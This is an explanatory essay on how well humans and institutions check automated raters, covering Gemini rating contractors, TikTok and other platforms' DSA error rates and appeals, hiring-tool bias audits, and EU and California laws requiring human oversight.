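More than 60 per cent of respondents sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time, and a third did so frequently every week. Raters are probably most likely to skip the items that most need careful reading. If Google or a supplier calculated accuracy only from completed ratings, the result could be too high.

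Many respondents also said they were given tasks they hadn't been trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87 per cent "regularly" got such tasks, but this seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". Forty-six per cent said it happened several times a week or more. Only 14 per cent found the standards for keeping their jobs completely clear. Nearly a third had been suspended, most of them without pay. One worker at another company, Outlier, was suspended for three months, with no formal way to appeal, until a manager stepped in. The worker concluded that an automatic flag had caused the suspension.

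Two instructions to raters could have made their ratings worse. Google used to encourage raters to pass on specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge. In late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood, according to a TechCrunch report that AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite. This removed a way for raters to refer answers to other people. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic, said managers told raters who didn't know something to save time by asking Gemini, Google's model. If a rater uses Gemini to check an answer from Gemini, a mistake the model makes consistently will count as correct.

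### The layoffs of 2025

In August 2025, more than 200 of these contractors lost their jobs without warning. Lauzon received a termination email on August 15 and, after asking why, was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project". Many of the workers thought the real reason was their complaints about pay and job insecurity. They had tried to form a union earlier in the year, and at least two took complaints of retaliation to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes.

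Others feared they had trained their replacement. Internal documents that WIRED saw suggest that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a Google system to rate answers automatically. A Texas rater at another supplier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about rating "AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks". But Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* points out that outsiders did not know whether the automated rater was good enough to take over. The number laid off was also only about a tenth of the 2,000 super raters GlobalLogic had hired at its peak. The documents are good evidence of a plan to automate the work, but much weaker evidence that automation caused these layoffs.

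Google replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions, and that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic had not commented when Goreja wrote in September. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google told the Guardian the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". This is consistent with the documents, because a company can train an automated rater on people's ratings without using those ratings to train the chatbot.

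An automated rater trained on ratings made under time limits would probably reproduce the effects of those limits, such as approving long answers without checking every fact. Testing it against more five-minute ratings wouldn't reveal the problem. Google could check for it by having experts rate a random sample of the same answers with as much time as they need.

### Moderators who lost their posts

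Content moderators have made similar complaints about training their successors. In July 2025, TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to close their team of about 150. Their union, ver.di, said AI and outside contractors would take over the work. A month later TikTok put several hundred British moderation jobs at risk, and said automation already removed more than 85 per cent of the posts taken down for breaking its rules. Some of the work was due to move to other offices and contractors, so automation can't explain all of the losses. Meta's staff say some of its moderation teams have shrunk too.

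Losing this work isn't purely a harm, since much of it is unpleasant. A Telus worker in the American survey described watching videos of people dying and of cats being tortured, but feared that opting out would mean having no tasks. Software that took over only the worst material could spare people a great deal of distress. Moderators who lose their jobs are spared it too, but they lose their income, and the company loses people who know how its rules apply to difficult cases.

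### Bainbridge's argument about lost skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the people who back up a machine may be badly prepared for it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which are often the hardest. But people learn to handle hard cases by doing the work regularly and seeing how it turns out, so their skill fades once a machine does the routine work. The problem may not show at first, because the first people to supervise the machine learned the job before it was automated, but their successors won't have that experience. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, and she concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

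The claim that people are left with the hardest cases has reasonable support. O'Brady told Isaacs that AI handles the simple requests, so complicated calls from angry customers now make up most of agents' work. Lee (2026) reported in *S. Korea* on a South Korean union survey in which average daily complaints rose from 8.55 to 10.08 after call centres adopted AI. In the same survey, 61 per cent of workers said that conditions had got worse. A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the whole increase, but 63 per cent of workers had received complaints about the AI systems themselves.

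When a chatbot takes over simple calls, good agents can look slow. Suppose 80 of every 100 calls are simple and take 4 minutes, and the other 20 are difficult and take 12. The average is 5.6 minutes. If the chatbot takes 60 of the simple calls, half of the remaining 40 are difficult and the agents' average rises to 8 minutes. An employer that kept the old target would penalise agents for handling a harder mix of calls.

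The evidence that skill fades is thinner. The best-known recent study comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out growths. In examinations without the AI, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The drop is worrying, but the study did not assign patients at random, and the number of examinations rose sharply over the same period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain part of it. The doctors may also have grown used to waiting for the AI's prompts, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

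Call-centre agents differ from Bainbridge's operators because they still talk to customers all day. New agents are probably at greater risk, because they may now start with angry calls instead of learning on simple ones. Human raters and inspectors are more like Bainbridge's operators, particularly if they see only the few items a machine refers to them and never learn whether their decisions were right.

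Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. In rating work, a random audit sample can serve much the same purpose. In Texas, for example, the audit sample gives human scorers ordinary essays to score. A call centre could likewise send some simple calls to new agents, which would use a few minutes of paid time for each call the chatbot could have taken.

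## Appeals, public audits and legal duties

A call-centre agent with a wrong score has few options if the employer both owns the recording and settles the dispute. Social media companies in the European Union have less freedom than such an employer under the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, they must explain each removal to the user and publish the error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest must also undergo an outside audit every year. The published figures seem to contradict one another, mostly because they measure different things.

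### What TikTok's 97.6 per cent measures

For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported "97.6% of automated enforcement decisions being confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today. This is the system's *precision*, the share of its removals that were right. Its *accuracy*, the share of all its decisions that were right, was 91.8 per cent. A third measure, *recall*, is the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches.

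Since July 2025 the Commission has required platforms to report all three in a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first results in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Some of those results follow.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% |
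| Instagram | 100% (rounded) | 97% | 73% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's automation missed nearly half of the rule-breaking content and still had an accuracy of 100 per cent. That can happen only if almost all the content in the calculation followed the rules, so that the missed posts had little effect on the accuracy figure.

TikTok's figures suggest the opposite kind of calculation. For every 1,000 violations, a recall of 93.8 per cent means 62 misses, and a precision of 97.6 per cent means about 23 wrongful removals. Those 85 errors make up 8.2 per cent of all decisions only if there were about 1,040 decisions in total. If TikTok worked out all three figures from the same items, about 96 per cent of the items broke the rules, and almost none were permitted videos that the system correctly left up. Facebook's and TikTok's accuracy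 figures therefore can't be compared, although both companies filled in the same box.

TikTok's recall figure, 93.8 per cent, also appears in Social Media Today as the share of violating content that TikTok's automation handled without human review. If the two are the same statistic, the recall figure leaves out violations that nobody found.

Precision is the most useful of the three to people whose videos are removed. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in those six months. If automation made 93.8 per cent of those removals and 2.4 per cent of the automated removals were wrong, it wrongly removed about 2.5 million pieces.

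The company's earlier figures don't reliably show whether accuracy is getting better or worse. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 99.2 per cent accuracy on 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025. A fourfold rise in removals within six months suggests that the counting rules changed, which may also have changed the error rate.

### How 30 per cent of appeals can succeed

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. These figures cover many platforms over two years and include decisions made by people as well as machines, so the reversal rate is not an error rate for automation.

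Even for a single platform, the two figures could both be right, because people appeal mostly when they think they have been wronged. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 24,000 of them, the same precision as TikTok. If 9,600 of the wronged users appeal, along with 22,400 of the 976,000 whose posts did break the rules, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will reverse 9,600 of the 32,000 appeals, or 30 per cent.

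Successful appeals still set a minimum for the number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, show how to test a platform's promises against that minimum. Some reversals aren't real admissions of a mistake, for example when a platform restores a post as a goodwill gesture. If ε is the share of reversals of this kind, then

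share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals ÷ removals

In one example, a platform promises that no more than 3 per cent of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has broken the promise unless more than 36 per cent of those reversals were not genuine admissions of error. This check doesn't require a sample or assumptions about who appeals.

The same calculation for TikTok gives a reinstatement rate of 4.6 per cent worldwide in the second half of 2025, nearly twice the error rate it reported for automated removals in the EU. It removed 379.8 million videos and reinstated 17.3 million, according to quarterly figures in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

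Removals by people could explain the difference only if TikTok reversed more than a fifth of them. Automation took down about 339 million of the videos. If it was wrong about 2.4 per cent of them, it can account for at most 8.1 million of the reinstated videos. The other 9.2 million would have to come from the 41 million that people removed.

This doesn't prove that the 97.6 per cent is wrong. The appeals are worldwide and the precision figure is European, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter. Agarwal and colleagues say that when two such counts clash, one should first suspect that they describe different sets of decisions. They also prove that comparing reversals with an internal audit's margin of error tests the audit's measurement and not the quality of moderation, because reversals and audit will still agree if moderation gets worse and the audit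 records it correctly. TikTok could settle the matter by publishing how many of its automated removals in the EU it later reversed, counted by the date of removal.

By the second quarter of 2026, TikTok was reinstating 6.3 million of 188.3 million removed videos, or 3.3 per cent, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. The fall in this rate may reflect better moderation, but a platform can also lower the rate by granting fewer appeals. One reason to question whether moderation improved is that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today.

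Agarwal and colleagues identify two gaps in the law that limit such checks. The DSA doesn't require platforms to set targets in advance, so a platform may have no target to be judged against. The law also doesn't define "accuracy". A platform could define it as the share of decisions that no appeal overturned, so every appeal it refused would improve the figure. This is plausible, since TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report* (2023) described the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure of its automated moderation.

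### Disputes that go to an outside body

A user in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, the largest such body to have published detailed results, judges whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, with reference to human rights. In the year to March 2026, it overturned 59 per cent of the 2,907 decisions in which it could see the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

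Most of those cases were about posts a platform left up, so the 59 per cent mainly reflects false accepts. About half concerned suspected hate speech alone. Three campaigning organisations submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre sided with them 68 per cent of the time. These organisations look for posts they believe break the rules, so their success shows that much hate speech stays online, but not how often the platforms misjudge it.

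For removals, the overturn rate was 52 per cent overall and 49 per cent for TikTok. The TikTok figure comes from only 83 cases, while the platform removed more than 100 million pieces of content in half of that period. A precision of 97.6 per cent and an overturn rate of 49 per cent can both be correct, because very few people take a dispute this far and those who do tend to have an arguable case.

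The 59 per cent overturn rate also leaves out most of the centre's cases. In another 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Counting those as errors would raise the rate to 88 per cent, but that figure would reflect the platforms' cooperation more than their judgement. The problem was worst for account suspensions. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in about a third of those.

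Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy, because the decisions don't bind the platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13 per cent. Two of the writers work for User Rights and the other three for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in wider use of the system, but the difference between TikTok and Meta is too large to dismiss for that reason. Similarly, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases involving the three campaigning organisations in which a platform had carried out its decision.

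### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can't check the platforms' error rates by re-rating a sample of moderation decisions, because the public records describe each decision without identifying the post. The Commission keeps these records in a database, and the eight platforms in Trujillo and colleagues' study added 630 million of them in the second half of 2025.

The platforms' own reports and the database don't agree even on the number of decisions. YouTube reported nearly 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user posts for breaching its terms, but the database has only 170,000. X reported 20.9 million such actions and entered none in the database. X also marked practically all its records as involving no automation, although it supposedly handled them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this combination implausible.

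The law also requires error rates for each official EU language. These would help show whether moderation is worse in Slovak or Maltese than in English, a difference that an overall average can hide. Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

The yearly audits should fill some of these gaps, since auditors can look inside the company. Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, but the findings are sometimes unfavourable. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the firm FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI also found that AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal products worked well enough, although AliExpress rated its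 own risk of fraud as very low.

A bigger weakness in this year's audits was that many auditors gave no opinion on matters that regulators were already investigating. KPMG declined to assess TikTok's transparency duties and its tools for reporting illegal content, among other things, and Deloitte excluded seven risks at the online shop Shein. The auditors argued that regulators had information they lacked. That may be true, but it leaves the public without an audit opinion on the matters that have caused the most concern, often while an investigation is far from finished.

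### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to screen job applicants to get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the software, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor may pay the auditor's fee.

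The audit's main statistic is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75. American federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

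The ratio doesn't measure how well the tool chooses candidates. A tool that picked candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1, and so would one that rejected the best women and accepted the same number of weaker ones. Finding such errors takes a reference standard, such as an independent assessment of the same candidates, and the law doesn't require one. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, but not age or disability.

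For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide a large gap further up the scale. Suppose men and women both average 50 points, but men's scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 10 against 8. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 63, about 10 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women will get an interview.

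Small groups cause the opposite problem. If every applicant has a 20 per cent chance of selection, the ratio for a group of 50 will still fall below 0.8 about one time in five by luck.

Enforcement has been a more basic problem than the choice of statistic. New York's state comptroller, its chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one.

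The law depends on candidates knowing about the tool, but an employer that ignores the law posts no audit and gives no notice, so its candidates don't know they have grounds to complain. The employer also first decides whether its software is covered. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and an inspector would have to see how managers actually use the score to prove otherwise.

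### When a person has to be involved

Other laws rely on a human decision-maker instead of, or in addition to, an audit. The laws below protect people whom machines rate or whose data machines use, so they give little help to a firm that buys badly inspected circuit boards.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An employer may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when they are necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

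A decision can still fall under Article 22 if a manager only clicks "approve". European data-protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled similarly against Uber in 2023. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud, but the court wasn't convinced that their role was much more than symbolic.

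The same year, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the firm that receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a call-scoring vendor could be making the decision if managers nearly always follow its scores.

The EU AI Act goes further by making human oversight a duty in itself. It classifies software for evaluating workers' performance or students' learning as high-risk, which would cover most call scoring and essay marking. Employers and schools must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system must be designed so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

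These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed the Act's original start date of 2 August 2026. The Act also makes an exception for some supporting roles. For example, a program that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from the teacher's usual pattern may be exempt from the high-risk rules, provided that it doesn't profile individuals or replace the teacher's assessment without proper human review.

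The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery riders. EU countries had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026, and what a worker can demand depends on each country's law. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also ask for an explanation of other significant automated decisions and have a person review them, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

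The directive requires platforms to employ enough reviewers and give them the training and authority to override the system. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline reviewers for overriding it. Without this protection, reviewers whose managers dislike overrides may rarely make them. Ordinary call-centre employees don't get these rights unless a digital labour platform organises their work.

California has two sets of regulations. The first, civil-rights rules in force since October 2025, confirms that an employer can be liable for discrimination by automated systems. These rules require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, and they make bias testing relevant to a legal claim, but they don't require a human reviewer.

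The state's privacy regulations do address human involvement. They apply to larger businesses that use automated decision-making technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including those on hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. These businesses must tell people about the technology in advance and explain how it works on request. They must often also let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

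A business avoids these duties if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. In California, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An evaluator who listens to the call before confirming a machine's score would probably meet this test, but one who confirms 200 scores an hour from a dashboard probably would not.

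Under the GDPR and California's privacy rules, human involvement can release an employer from other duties, which gives the employer a reason to overstate it. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive require human involvement. None of these laws requires the employer to count how many of the machine's errors reviewers catch, so an employer could meet every requirement on training and authority with reviewers who miss most of the errors.

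### The dispute over oversight rules

The legal scholar Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. Green argued first that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, even when the policies require it to be "meaningful." They misjudge when the machine is wrong, and they override good advice as well as bad.

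Green's second argument was that requiring a human reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe, so a public body can adopt it more easily. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the reviewer instead of the people who chose the system. Green would require an agency to justify using the machine at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can oversee it. The public would also get a say before it went into use.

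Defenders reply that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who also criticize careless oversight rules, write that a person can explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the affected individual with respect. A worker who loses a job may reasonably want someone to answer for the decision even if the machine was right. A right of appeal is also worth very little unless a named person can change the result.

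The experiments on human checkers support part of Green's first argument, but the Swedish breast-screening trial showed that human involvement isn't always futile. Its radiologists were specialists doing familiar work, and its organisers measured the outcome, which is close to what Green wants agencies to do.

The defenders' case is strongest for appeals. An appeal gives the reviewer one disputed case, someone's reasons for disputing it, and possibly facts that the machine never had, whereas a reviewer watching a stream of mostly correct ratings has to notice the rare bad one unaided. Platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions on appeal in the EU, which is a great deal of correction even if a fair number of those reversals were mistakes or gestures of goodwill.

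Appeals don't answer Green's second argument, though. They come after the harm and leave the injured person to find the error. A company could even use a good appeals system to excuse careless automation, by arguing that anyone wronged can complain.

Much of the disagreement depends on what would happen without the rule. Green is right that a weak oversight rule can do harm if the employer would otherwise have kept human raters, because the rule makes it acceptable to replace them. But the same rule leaves workers better off if the employer would have used the machine anyway, with nobody to appeal to. Legislators can reduce the conflict by requiring employers to provide evidence that human review works, as well as the reviewers. For example, an employer that relies on human review could be required to publish how many planted errors its reviewers caught.

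### Who is in a position to check

The organisations that check machine raters differ in what they can see and what they can force anyone to do.

| Checker | Independence | Access | Power to compel repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None, since it gains from good results | The machine itself, but often not what happens after a rating | Can repair its own product, but may have little reason to |
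| Employer or platform | Little | Items, ratings and overrides, but not always the machine | Can change thresholds, correct ratings or drop the vendor |
| Hired auditor | Partial, since the client usually pays | What the client supplies, or what the law entitles it to see | None beyond a bad report |
| Outside dispute body | Fairly high, although platforms pay the costs | Only the cases people bring, and often not the content | None under the DSA |
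| Public body | High, unless it runs the machine itself | Potentially everything, given the legal powers and staff | Fines, orders or direct control |

No checker in the table is strong on everything. Vendors and employers can find errors most easily but have the least reason to publish them. In Texas, for example, Cambium assessed its own essay-scoring engine.

Hired auditors are an improvement only if someone other than the client decides what they examine. A client that chooses for itself can pay for an accurate answer to an easy question. New York's law prevents this by fixing the question in advance, but the question is so narrow that a useless tool can do well. The DSA's audits are much broader, but the auditors have left out some of the hardest parts.

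Public bodies have the strongest formal powers. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide revenue (RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*, 2026). It has also preliminarily found that Meta's process for challenging moderation decisions breaks the law (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). But the investigation that precedes a fine can take years, and the fine doesn't restore anyone's post. New York's experience shows that legal powers achieve little if the agency can't find violations. Government beef graders can act faster because they work in the plant and can change a grade before the carcass is sold.

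A public body can also have a conflict of interest. The Texas Education Agency saves money by using the essay engine and also runs the rescoring process. A separate state auditor could check the engine with less reason to want a favorable result, much as New York's comptroller checked the city's own department.

Access and independence can come from different organisations. A platform could keep the content on its own computers while a regulator picked decisions at random, including cases where the system had taken no action, and outside reviewers rated the posts without seeing the original verdicts. Dispute bodies already employ people who judge posts against platforms' rules. If they also rated posts from a few thousand randomly chosen decisions a year, the public would have an error rate that didn't depend on who had complained or on how the platform chose to define accuracy.
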